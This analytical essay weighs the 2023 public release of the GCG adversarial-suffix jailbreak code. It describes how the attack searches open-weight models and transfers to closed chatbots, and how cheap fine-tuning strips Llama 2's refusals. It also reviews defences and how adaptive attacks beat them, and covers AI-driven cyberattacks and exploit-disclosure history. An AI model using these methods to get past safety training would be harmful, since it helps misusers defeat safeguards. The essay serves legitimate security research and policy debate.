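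Zou and colleagues don't say what finding would have led them to withhold the code. A defender of the release could infer from their premises that attack code should stay private if handwritten jailbreaks no longer work on the models it works on, or if those models, once jailbroken, could give real help with a weapon or act on their own where mistakes could do serious harm. Since the code would still be available after the models of 2023 were replaced, the team would also have had to apply this test to the models they expected over the next few years.

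Carlini applies his own threshold much earlier, when he chooses what to work on. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that he avoids morally fraught ideas at that stage, so he seldom has to decide whether to withhold a result. He could not think of a vulnerability he had decided not to pursue for ethical reasons, or of an attack that he and his colleagues had found and then kept back because of the harm it would cause. This approach suits a researcher who can foresee what he will find, but the 2023 team had not foreseen that their attack would work on ChatGPT.

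## Did the release give misusers something they lacked?

Zou and colleagues called the added harm small. Whether that claim is right depends on what misusers could already do in July 2023 and what they would soon have worked out for themselves. Handwritten jailbreaks were online for anyone to try, which is evidence on the first point, and the paper's comparison of the new attack with its closest predecessor is evidence on the second.

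### The case against releasing the code

In their slides, Wang and colleagues describe the attack as two steps. The attacker runs a search on an open-weight model, which they call "somewhat involved, but pretty simple", and then copies the result into a public chatbot. Only the search takes expertise, and the released code automates most of it for people who couldn't have written that code themselves.

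The code can also produce strings faster than companies can block them. The week after the release, WIRED reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each blocked the attacks described in the paper, but new strings that Kolter gave the magazine worked on both ChatGPT and Bard. To block a string, a company has to find out about it, change its system and make sure the change doesn't disrupt ordinary customers, while a misuser only has to run the program again. Kolter compared the flaw to a buffer overflow, a classic software bug that lets an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it, because attackers can use both for many purposes.

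The danger extends beyond the people who can run the code, because one person can run it and give the resulting strings to thousands who can't. Channels for sharing them already existed in 2023. That April, Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert had a jailbreak website and a newsletter on the subject that he said had several thousand followers.

This is a serious argument, but it is hard to find a named person who made it at the time. Reporters in July and August 2023 quoted experts on the flaw but not on whether the code should have been public. Somesh Jha, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked at Google, told Metz of The New York Times that the paper was "a game changer" that could make the industry rethink its safeguards, and that governments might legislate if such flaws kept turning up. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped test the technology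 behind ChatGPT, said that the work showed the "brittleness" of the companies' defences.

Bruce Schneier reprinted a working attack string on his blog, Schneier on Security. His readers argued about whether bomb recipes were already available in libraries, whether a filter could catch such obvious gibberish, and whether legislators would respond by banning jailbreaks.

This silence is weak evidence that the code was harmless. Machine learning researchers often publish code with their papers, so outsiders may not have seen the release as a separate decision.

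### Was the attack available anyway?

Jailbreaks were already available before the release. In April 2023, MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* called language models "ridiculously easy to misuse" and warned that misusing them took no programming skills.

The best handwritten jailbreaks also seem to have worked better than the new strings. Five of those that Shen and colleagues collected had a 95% success rate on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, higher than the team's four strings achieved together. The two groups used different requests and judged success differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a misuser with access to both in August 2023 would have had little reason to choose the new strings.

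The evidence is mixed on whether misusers already had an automatic way of making new jailbreaks. GCG belongs to a family of older methods that use a model's internal values to decide which word fragments to replace. HotFlip, from 2017, made the single replacement it estimated would work best. AutoPrompt, from 2020, tested several promising replacements before choosing one, but only at one position in the string at a time, whereas GCG compares replacements at every position. Kolter said in his talk that this use of a model's internal values was "not a new thing" and that his team had only used it slightly differently.

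Earlier attacks had also transferred from small models to large ones. Zou and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Jones and colleagues built three-token strings that provoked toxic text from GPT-2, an old open-weight model. About half of the strings also worked on davinci-002, a later OpenAI model.

Yet in the same paper, Zou and colleagues make strong claims to novelty. They say that earlier attempts to generate jailbreaks automatically had "limited success" and that, to their knowledge, their attacks were the first to transfer reliably across many models. Kolter later described the paper as the first demonstration of an automated attack of this kind, on the website of Gray Swan, a security company that he and Fredrikson founded. The company tests AI systems for paying clients, so he has a commercial reason to stress how new the work was, but he and his colleagues had said much the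 same before Gray Swan existed.

The comparison with AutoPrompt is the best evidence of how much was new. The researchers ran the released attack and AutoPrompt on Vicuna and Llama 2 with the same amount of computation.

| Task | Model | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model write one exact harmful sentence | Vicuna | 25% | 88% |
| | Llama 2 | 3% | 57% |
| Find a separate suffix for each harmful request | Vicuna | 95% | 99% |
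| | Llama 2 | 45% | 56% |
| Find one suffix, then try it on 100 new requests | Vicuna | 98% | 98% |
| | Llama 2 | 35% | 84% |

Two other earlier methods never got above 11% on any of these tasks.

GCG's biggest advantage over AutoPrompt was in making models produce exact sentences, which matters least for misuse. Anyone who wants a particular threat in writing can type it himself. A misuser would have more use for a single string that works on whatever he asks. For such strings, GCG more than doubled AutoPrompt's success rate on Llama 2, the harder target, but the two methods did equally well on Vicuna.

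The tie between GCG and AutoPrompt on Vicuna counts against the claim that GCG gave misusers a new ability to attack ChatGPT. The team found its strings for the closed chatbots by searching on Vicuna and a similar model, Guanaco, so AutoPrompt, a three-year-old method, might also have produced strings that broke ChatGPT. This is a guess, because the paper reports no test of AutoPrompt's strings on closed chatbots.

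The tie is also less damaging than it looks, because Zou and colleagues tested a modified AutoPrompt. They gave it the rest of their own design, which tries to make the model open its reply agreeably and searches over many requests together. A misuser who downloaded AutoPrompt in 2022 would have had the search method without a good target for it.

So on Vicuna, at least, the valuable new part was the design around the search, which a reader can learn from a few paragraphs of the paper. This weakens the claim that the attack was available before July 2023, but it also suggests that the description of the method would have given misusers much of what they gained, even without the code.

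### How something easy can stay undiscovered

A simple method can go unused for years if nobody has a reason to try it. That fits the guess by Zou and colleagues that earlier researchers had been busy with programs that classify text, for instance as praise or complaint. Those researchers had to preserve the meaning of the text, so they looked for subtle changes, such as swapping in synonyms. Gibberish that gets past a chatbot's refusals is still evidence of a flaw, since no string of characters should make the chatbot explain how to build a bomb. But chatbots capable enough to be worth attacking this way had only just appeared.

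Kolter's team got better results by working with real text and accepting rough estimates. Many researchers had tried treating text as if it were continuous, like the brightness of a pixel. Kolter explained that this makes the search much easier, but the solution then corresponds to no actual words, so nobody can type it into ChatGPT.

The parts of the attack also came from different groups. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand already knew that a chatbot which starts by agreeing tends to carry on. Language researchers had the search methods, and researchers working on images and sound had shown that one alteration could fool a model on many inputs. Zou and colleagues attribute the attack's reliability to the "careful combination" of existing parts. Whoever assembled them had to know about all of them and have some reason to expect the combination to work.

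By June 2023 there was such a reason. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and his co-authors altered images to make models that accept them produce harmful text. Existing text-only attacks did much worse, but they conjectured that better ones might succeed and called on other researchers to look for them. The July attack confirmed this, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) noted that October.

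Carlini, a well-known specialist, had already said in print where to look, which supports the claim that someone else would have found the attack. But this is not an example of independent discovery, because he discussed the project with the team that found the attack and later became a co-author.

Another group used one AI system to devise ways of persuading others to break their safety rules, which made jailbreaking about 25 times faster, according to Scientific American. This approach owes little to GCG's search, which suggests that automatic jailbreaks did not depend on a single idea. But it came after the 2023 paper had shown that automation could work, so we can't tell from it what would have happened without that example.

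On this evidence, a delay of months seems more likely than one of many years. The search methods had been improving since 2017, the conjecture was public, and chatbots had become the most interesting target in the field. But another group of academics would most likely have made the discovery, and they would probably have published it too.

The argument that others would have discovered the attack independently is convincing about researchers but rather weak about misusers. Zou and colleagues' premise concerned a dedicated team intent on misuse, which had much less reason than researchers to look for the attack. It would have had to work for weeks or months on a problem that specialists were reporting as unsolved, when it could already copy a working jailbreak from a website for free. Plenty of people who would never take a month to build a tool will download it if it is free, so a team's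 unwillingness to invent the attack doesn't show that it had little need for it.

### Who gained?

The release gave casual users a string to paste into a chatbot, but it was a rather unreliable jailbreak that companies were already blocking, and a search would turn up better ones. On the day of the release, the programmer Willison (2023) tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT and found that it worked exactly as described. However, one of Schneier's readers relayed a report from The Register in which a Google researcher said that the paper's examples did not work on Bard, and Kolter conceded that some randomness was involved. Casual users had no need to run the attack code and probably no means of doing so.

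A misuser with machine learning and programming skills could have rebuilt the attack from the paper. The code spared him that work, along with the risk of getting a small detail wrong and concluding that the attack didn't work. This benefit was real but temporary, and it didn't make the chatbot's answers more dangerous.

The code most helped people who could run research software but not write it. They still needed serious hardware. The notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Universal Jailbreaks with Zico Kolter, Andy Zou, and Asher Trockman* describe a search spread over several graphics processors. A misuser who had that hardware and an open-weight model to run on it could more simply remove the model's refusals altogether.

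In the summer of 2023, researchers on a training programme for AI safety removed the safeguards from the largest version of Llama 2 by training it a little further on one graphics processor, for less than $200. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* reports that the resulting model kept its useful abilities and stopped refusing harmful requests. Someone with a copy of such a model would not need to find a new attack string whenever a company changed its safeguards, because no company could change that copy. Many people didn't have to do the training themselves, because "uncensored" models like the one that helped to write AdvBench were already online.

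Open-weight models have remained easier to compromise than closed ones. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies said they were about 15 times easier.

For someone who already had an unrestricted open-weight model, GCG could add only access to more capable closed chatbots. In 2023 that access was less useful than you would think from the headline figures. The Center for AI Safety rated Llama 2 as powerful as GPT-3.5. If that is right, the attack worked very well against GPT-3.5 but gave him roughly what he already had on his own machine. GPT-4 and Claude 2 were more capable, but the attack was much weaker against them.

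Attackers did not yet need automation even for prompt injection, the danger that most worried Kolter. He told his audience that it was "trivial" to do by hand and pointed to Tensor Trust, an online competition in which players try to trick each other's models. Attackers there were doing well with ordinary prose.

People could still outdo the automated attack in other ways, as the team showed by quickly rewording failed requests. That advantage has since shrunk. In the 2026 Latent Space podcast episode *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, Kolter said that Shade, Gray Swan's automatic attack system, had become "quite a bit better" than human testers at breaking models. Fredrikson said that Shade finds more flaws than they do in a fixed amount of time on a particular set of tasks, but is not yet superhuman in general.

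Shade is very different from the 2023 program. According to Kolter, reaching this level required specially trained models and a lot of data from skilled human attackers, and leading chatbots are poor at the job because they tend to refuse it. So the automation that critics would have had reason to fear in 2023 did arrive, but building it required much more than downloading public code.

An automatic attack also becomes more useful as handwritten jailbreaks become harder to find. Davies reports that the time testers needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A misuser has little use for a program that searches for jailbreaks if he can find one himself in ten minutes, but he may want the program if it would take him seven hours.

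### The quarrel over open-weight models

In the summer of 2023, some people blamed Meta rather than the researchers who released the code. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the attack as "made possible by open source language models". The Center argued that Meta could not guard against misuse of Llama 2 because it let anyone download the model, and that researchers could now study Llama 2 to break other companies' chatbots. One open model could therefore "jeopardize the security of many other AI systems".

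This objection concerns who should publish a model, so someone could accept it and still think that Zou and colleagues were right to publish everything they had, including the attack code. The Center, where Wang worked, was more or less in this position. It criticised Meta for letting anyone download a model in the same week that the attack it had helped to produce was publicly available.

The two positions are consistent, since the Center could say that attack code is a warning about a flaw, while a powerful model is a general tool that others can use for harm. But both releases are permanent, both serve honest and dishonest users, and both rest on the hope that openness will help defenders more than attackers. Anyone who finds that hope convincing for attack code should explain why they reject it for model weights.

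The newsletter also blamed the wrong model. The team used Vicuna and Guanaco, which other researchers had adapted from Meta's first LLaMA, to develop the strings for its attacks on closed chatbots. Meta had meant to restrict access to that first LLaMA, and its weights became public only after what the Center itself calls a security breach. The team also attacked Llama 2 directly, but its attack on ChatGPT did not depend on Meta's decision to release Llama 2.

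Four days after the release, Schneier predicted on his blog, Schneier on Security, that people would cite the attack as an argument against open source, which he called "a terrible argument". He pointed out that people had long said the same about ordinary software, on the grounds that open code lets attackers see its flaws. In his view, what researchers learn by inspecting open systems is essential for making closed ones safer. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, similarly told WIRED that the study showed how important open models were for research into the weaknesses of AI. Metz reported that Meta defended openness by saying it would speed up progress and help people understand the risks.

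Schneier's comparison with software is weaker because of a point he made in the same post. Inspecting open software helps because someone finds the bug and then fixes it, but he did not think anyone would ever fully secure language models against this kind of attack. If he is right, open models let defenders learn about the flaw without giving them a complete way to remove it, while attackers can use what they learn immediately. Openness would then favor defenders less than it does in ordinary software, though they may still gain from partial fixes and from knowing what not to rely on.

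How much blame open models deserve also depends on why the attacks transfer. Solar-Lezama, like Kolter, attributed the transfer to shared training text when he spoke to WIRED. If they are right, the weakness in ChatGPT came from OpenAI's training and would have existed even if Meta had never released anything. Open models gave outsiders an easy way to find it. The Center's phrase "made possible" is a fair description of how the team worked, but it does not separate the cause of the flaw from the means of discovering it.

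Companies with closed models also expose themselves to some extent, because outsiders can use a chatbot's answers to train a rough copy of it. Zou and colleagues report that strings built on Llama models trained on Claude's answers transferred better to closed chatbots than strings built on the other models they tried. Such a copy still has to start from an open model, so this doesn't absolve Meta of responsibility. But a company cannot fully protect itself by keeping its weights secret.

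By September 2023 the dispute had widened from the attack to open AI in general. Clark (2023), a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter Import AI, called open AI a "wedge issue". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly kept their models closed while Meta did the opposite, and he saw this split as part of a wider culture war over how to make AI safe. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, which describes how fine-tuning stripped the refusals from Llama 2, urged Meta to reconsider its policy of releasing powerful models. Its result supports that request better than GCG does, because it shows that safety training gives almost no protection once the weights are public, whereas GCG shows that the protection is also poor when they aren't.

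Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought both sides were trying to protect the wrong thing. He told WIRED that keeping AI's abilities away from bad actors was "a horse that's already fled the barn". He hoped the attack would persuade safety researchers to spend less effort on making models behave safely and more on protecting the systems that misuse damages, such as social networks facing large amounts of AI-written disinformation. If misusers will have capable models regardless, withholding attack code or weights can't achieve much.

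He was largely right about the models of 2023, since a determined person could get an unrestricted model about as good as GPT-3.5 for the price of a cheap laptop or less. His advice suits disinformation better than some other dangers. A social network can look for fake accounts whether a person or a chatbot wrote their posts, but there is no comparable place to catch someone who has asked a chatbot for help with a weapon and then logged off. The chatbot's refusal may be one of the few barriers to that kind of harm, so a tool that removes it matters more.

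## What did defenders and misusers do with the code?

Researchers took up the code quickly. By April 2025, 3,836 people had starred (roughly, bookmarked) its page on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 519 had made their own copies, according to Ecosyste.ms. Kolter counted more than 400 citations of the paper in under a year and described a "gold rush" of research on both jailbreaking and defence. These numbers don't separate defenders from misusers, but the record is much fuller for defenders because researchers publish what they do with an attack and misusers don't.

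### Four defences

The most obvious weakness of GCG's strings is that they look like gibberish. A language model can measure how improbable a text is, called its perplexity, so a company can block messages that score too high. In September 2023, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues) tested such a filter with five small open-weight models. It caught essentially every GCG prompt. Attackers who knew about the filter could not easily evade it with the same search, because strings that were both plausible and effective were hard to find. But the filter also flagged about one in ten ordinary requests, far too many for a commercial service.

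Jain and colleagues also had ChatGPT reword each request before the target model received it, which usually removed the suffix. On Vicuna the attack success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix. The model's answers to ordinary requests became about a tenth worse by the researchers' measure.

Google later tried a perplexity filter on its Gemini models. It worked extremely well against an attack that produces gibberish but poorly against one that produces readable text, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Handwritten jailbreaks, the kind most people had, are also readable, so such a filter is of little use against them.

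In October 2023, ten weeks after the release, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) at the University of Pennsylvania published a second defence in *SmoothLLM*. They had noticed that GCG's strings are fragile. Randomly changing a tenth of the characters could push the attack's success rate below 1%, while a person or a model can usually still understand an ordinary request with a few typing errors. Their defence makes several copies of each message, alters each copy at random, and follows the majority of the model's replies.

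The vote makes the defence much more reliable than using a single altered copy. Suppose random changes disable the string in 80% of copies. With one copy, the jailbreak still works one time in five. With ten copies altered independently, at least half will be harmless more than 99% of the time. Robey and colleagues derived a general formula for this probability, using the simplifying assumption that a string stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. In their experiments, using more than six copies reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both.

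The company has to run its model several times for each message, but seldom more than 20, while an attacker using GCG needed about 256,000 queries to produce one string. The defence also made answers worse. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77.4% to 71.9%, though a variant of the defence avoided most of this loss on another test. The defence was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes readable jailbreaks for another, and only halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

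Unlike these two defences, adversarial training changes the model itself, by showing it attacks during training and teaching it to refuse them. This looked impractical at first because a single GCG string could take hours to produce, even on several graphics processors. Jain and colleagues trained a model on attacks written by people instead, but GCG still succeeded against that model about 95% of the time.

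In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed to run GCG against a model while training it. GCG then succeeded against the trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% against a small version of Llama 2. But the model had mostly learned to resist GCG rather than attacks in general. In a later comparison, it complied with 7.8% of requests that used GCG and 68.7% of those that used an attack written in readable text. It also scored 6.0 on a conversation test, while a conventionally trained model of the same family scored 7.6.

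That comparison comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Their own defence acts on the model's internal patterns rather than the wording of the attack. They trained models so that patterns that normally lead to a harmful answer lead instead to a refusal or nonsense, even if the model has already begun to comply. On a small Llama 3 model, this reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5%, although the training had not used GCG, and barely changed the model's conversation score. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that determined attackers who adapted to each defence got past all 12 they tested, including circuit breakers, in most cases more than 90% of the time.

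### How much the public code contributed

These defences depended on the code to different degrees. Adversarial training against GCG needs the program itself, because it has to generate new attack strings as the model changes. The perplexity filter and the randomised copies needed hundreds of strings. Anyone could have thought of a gibberish filter after seeing one string in a newspaper, but one string isn't enough to measure how many the filter catches or to discover that nearly all of them are fragile. Circuit breakers were tested against several attacks, and GCG was only one of them.

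Some of this work came from members of the 2023 team, who would have had the code even if they had not published it. Zou and Wang co-wrote *HarmBench*, and Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson co-wrote the paper on circuit breakers. The work of Jain and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, and of Robey and colleagues is clearer evidence for publication. Both groups were outside the 2023 team and the four companies it had warned, and both had useful results within weeks. A private release to the companies would not have reached them, though they might have got the code by asking.

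Researchers also used the code as a common point of comparison. Mazeika and colleagues list ten papers on attacks, and five of those that introduced other attacks compared them with GCG. This partly supports the argument that people comparing methods need the same program. But running the same published code was not enough for a fair comparison, because the ten papers used at least nine different ways of testing, and the length of reply that a researcher let the model generate could by itself change the measured success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* added a shared set of 510 harmful requests and a shared method of scoring, and its makers used them to test 18 attacks against 33 models and defences. No attack or defence was consistently effective. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still describes *HarmBench* as especially valuable for developing attacks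 and defences together.

Having a convenient attack available also did some harm. Nasr and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2023 paper, complain that inventors of new defences tend to test them with GCG or a similar attack without adapting it, and often with little computing power. The defences pass, and the inventors report that they are robust. For most of the 12 defences, the inventors had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues argue that, in this respect, the testing of language model defences was worse in 2025 than the testing of image defences had been ten years earlier.

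This limits the benefit that supporters of the release can claim. The public code made it quick to find out that a defence was bad if it failed against GCG, but a defence that survives GCG may still be bad, and for two years many researchers seem to have overlooked this. This is hardly a reason to have kept the code private, because the usual alternative is a fixed list of old jailbreaks, which the same critics object to just as strongly.

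### nanoGCG and the authors' company

On 25 July 2024, Gray Swan, the security company that Kolter and Fredrikson founded, announced a new version of the attack that was much easier to use (*nanoGCG*, 2024). A notice went up on the original code's page a week later. Unlike the 2023 program, which supported only two families of models, the new one worked with open-weight models in the standard format used on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took only a few lines of code to run. Gray Swan said it was making the attack "more accessible than ever" and hoped that people would build on the program or use it to check the safeguards of their own systems. The announcement does not discuss misuse or revisit the 2023 claim that the added harm would be small "for the time being".

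Gray Swan has close ties to the 2023 team. It credits the attack to members of its founding team and collaborators at Google DeepMind. In their paper on circuit breakers, Zou, Phan and colleagues state that Zou and Fredrikson did that work while at Gray Swan and that Kolter advised the company.

Besides its testing business, Gray Swan develops safeguards, so it gains when companies worry about jailbreaks. A free and famous attack is good advertising, since anyone who runs it on their own model and dislikes the result is a possible customer. In June 2024 the company presented Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers and other controls, on which GCG never succeeded, and in July it made GCG easier to run.

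None of this shows bad faith. Academics release improved versions of their software all the time, and a company that cared only about revenue might have charged for this one. Nor can the interest explain the decision of July 2023, since the company did not exist yet. It does matter for how far to trust what the founders said afterwards about the attack's importance. On the company's website in 2024, Kolter called GCG and its improved variants the state of the art in fully automatic jailbreaking. A year later, Nasr and colleagues described automatic attacks of this general kind as slow, expensive and routinely outdone by skilled people. (Nasr had by then moved to OpenAI and Carlini to Anthropic, and those companies have interests of their own.)

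How much nanoGCG helped misusers depends largely on whether the attack strings it generates also work on closed models, because misusers have easier ways to remove an open-weight model's refusals.

### How well the attack works now

It works badly on most recent closed models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), from September 2026, gives these success rates for GCG:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
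|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 98.3% | 99% |
| Vicuna | 97.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 26.7% | 40% |
| Llama 2 | 23.7% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.3% | 2% |

GPT-3.5 was still just as vulnerable three years after the team warned OpenAI. The company seems to have dealt with the flaw by moving its customers to newer models. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, is about the same as the figure for Claude 2 in July 2023, so Anthropic's main models show little decline.

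Tests of prompt injection found a similar pattern. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes strings built on a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family and then tried on other models. They succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 22% to 30% of the time on much larger Qwen models. The strings worked better on related models than on unrelated ones, which fits Zou and colleagues' guess about why strings built on Vicuna worked so well on GPT-3.5.

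GCG works better when the attacker can run it directly on the target model. In September 2025, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* reported average success rates of 62.6% on Qwen models and 39.9% on Llama models, but only 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A stronger language model judged whether each answer was harmful. A common but cruder method, which checks only how the reply begins, gave much higher rates, so some older success rates are probably inflated.

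A low success rate is less reassuring for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because an attacker who plants the same hidden instruction where thousands of AI assistants will read it may be satisfied with 2%. A model that resists GCG can also still be vulnerable to other attacks. In the September 2026 comparison, another published attack got Claude Sonnet 4 to comply with 44% of requests when allowed repeated attempts.

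### The record of misuse

The best recent evidence on what attackers do with AI comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that in November 2026 NCSC officials described "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. The attackers used what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let a language model carry out a break-in largely by itself. These programs look for weaknesses in everything the victim has connected to the internet and try them one after another. The attackers used either a cheap open-weight model or a closed model, which they accessed through illegal resellers.

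Neither CyberScoop nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, mentions adversarial suffixes. These attackers probably had little reason to use them, since refusals were evidently not what had been holding them back. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference that month that attackers were using older models with safeguards that are "easy to overcome". If a model refused, they could start a new session and try again, which worked well enough for many groups. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model a target and asked it to find a way in, with hardly any further instruction, and the model found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

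So far this supports Zou and colleagues, who argued that misusers had other ways to get what they wanted. The rest of the NCSC's account supports them less. The agency found that none of the weaknesses was new and that the tools gave attackers "no new capability", according to Martin. But it also described a real improvement in what attackers could do, because the tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run on a large scale. Someone who had assessed these frameworks in advance only by whether they let attackers do anything new would have missed the harm. The 2023 argument that handwritten jailbreaks already existed could miss harm in the same way, because it considers what people can do before and after a release but not how quickly and cheaply they can do it.

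The frameworks are also dual-use, like the 2023 code. Their makers designed them for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws, but attackers then put them to their own use. An offensive framework automates the break-in, which used to take skilled people a lot of time, whereas GCG automates only the step of getting a model to agree, which already took little effort in 2023.

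Official accounts that don't mention suffixes are weak evidence that nobody misused the code. A break-in has a victim who may notice and report it, but when someone uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a crime, only the company that runs the chatbot has any record of it. If he runs the model on his own computer, nobody does. Investigators who find a crime usually start from its effects, such as stolen data or a fraudulent message, and these seldom show how the criminal got a model to help. Resold access makes misuse even harder to trace, because the account belongs to somebody else. A company that notices a jailbreak can also block it quietly, and it has little reason to publicize that its safeguards failed.

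GCG's strings are easier to look for than other jailbreaks because they are such improbable text. The filter of Jain and colleagues caught almost all of them, and a company could run a similar filter over its stored conversations and have people weed out the false alarms. If a large AI company did that for the months after July 2023 and published the result, a count near zero would be good evidence that few people had used the strings on its chatbots. The count would still miss anyone who used the attack to find readable strings or ran it against a model at home.

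## What are security researchers' norms for publishing exploits?

Software security researchers faced the same decision as Zou and colleagues decades earlier. An exploit is working code or input that takes advantage of a security flaw. A proof of concept is an exploit meant to show that the flaw is real. Under full disclosure, a researcher publishes all the details of a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the maker privately first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Most researchers now give makers some time before describing a flaw in public, but they agree much less about whether and when to publish an exploit.

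### Why researchers stopped keeping quiet

In the early years of computer networks, researchers who found a flaw told the product's maker privately. From 1988 they could also tell CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which checked the report, alerted the maker and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) explained in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that makers had no reason to hurry because nothing would be published until there was a fix, and that keeping a flaw secret was easier than fixing it. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to publish, and many flaws stayed open for years.

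In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could describe a flaw and discuss what to do about it. CERT/CC's advisories were often vague, and Bugtraq's members wanted the details. The first message in its archive was about a recent CERT advisory, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the sender for leaving out the "legal noise", according to *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers who became security professionals. Bugtraq was the best-known home of full disclosure, but it had some limits. Chasin's welcome message said that the list was for preventing break-ins, not for committing them. He began to moderate it in 1995 because of the noise, and moderators later kept out credit card numbers and exploits with hidden malicious code.

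Schneier gave the movement its best-known defence in a later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. His argument is mostly about money. A software flaw hurts users far more than the company that sells the software, so the company treats it as a public relations problem. Companies ignored flaws that researchers reported privately. When researchers announced a flaw but withheld the details, companies called it "theoretical" and still did nothing. They started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything, because a quick patch was the only way to get good press.

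Microsoft was hackers' favourite target. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator access copy the scrambled passwords out of Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a secure system. Microsoft replied that this was not a security flaw. Other hackers then released a password cracker, and later Back Orifice, a program for easily taking over other people's Windows computers. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's highest priority, and Microsoft was hiring hackers.

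Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign with this change. They may well be right, but some of their evidence comes from interviews with the hackers. Microsoft also had another good reason to change after a series of destructive worms (programs that copy themselves from computer to computer) in 2001.

Researchers could practice full disclosure and still warn the maker first. Rauch (1999), who had founded the company that ran Bugtraq, pointed out in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?* that the list always encouraged people to notify the maker before they posted, and that many did. He thought secrecy rested on the mistaken assumption that the honest person who reports a flaw is the first to find it. Criminals sometimes had an exploit for months or years before the maker heard of the flaw. In his view, an administrator was better off knowing about a flaw that had no patch, since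 she could at least look for a way around it.

### The people who wanted it stopped

The strongest attack on full disclosure came from Culp (2001), who ran Microsoft's security response centre. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, he discussed five worms from the previous year: Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. He wrote that researchers had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting every flaw these worms used, and that the worms used the published techniques, in some cases with the same file names and identical code.

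He also disputed the claimed benefits of publishing exploits. An administrator can install a patch without knowing how the exploit works, he argued, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He said publication had not frightened people into protecting themselves either. Patches had been available before the worms appeared, some for a year, but few users had installed them.

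If people don't install patches even after researchers have published an exploit, publishing it has failed as a warning. But secrecy would not have protected them for long either, because their computers would have stayed open to anyone who worked out the flaw from the patch. Culp replied that it is even more important to be careful with dangerous information where patching works badly.

Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied within weeks that there was in fact a fire. He also pointed out that Culp had asked researchers to keep details to themselves without promising that Microsoft would then fix flaws quickly. Schneier wrote that there would be a powerful argument for secrecy if software makers could be relied on to fix flaws promptly.

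Like Microsoft, some hackers opposed full disclosure. The University of Fribourg, which keeps an archive of hacker documents, dates their "antisec" movement to 1998 and 1999. In July 2009 a group using that name broke into ImageShack, an image-hosting site, and replaced users' pictures with its manifesto. rxxayywzzr (2009) posted a copy, titled *imageshack - pwned for anti-sec*, to the Full Disclosure mailing list. According to the manifesto, the security industry publishes exploits to scare people into buying firewalls and antivirus software, while "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who use other people's tools, copy the exploits and attack every server they can. It ends by threatening anyone who runs a security blog or distributes exploits.

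Opponents of disclosure who broke into servers to protest against break-ins weakened their own case. Some opponents may also have had a selfish motive, since a hacker can no longer use a private exploit once the maker fixes the flaw. But their complaint about script kiddies was the same as Culp's, and Schneier accepted much of it. In his essay defending full disclosure against Culp, he calls it "irresponsible, and possibly criminal" to distribute exploits that are easy to use.

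### How coordinated disclosure works

The deadline was a compromise between the two sides. On 3 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from then on it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Government Technology that this would help "the bad guys", who don't need 45 days. He also thought CERT/CC would have drawn complaints whatever it did.

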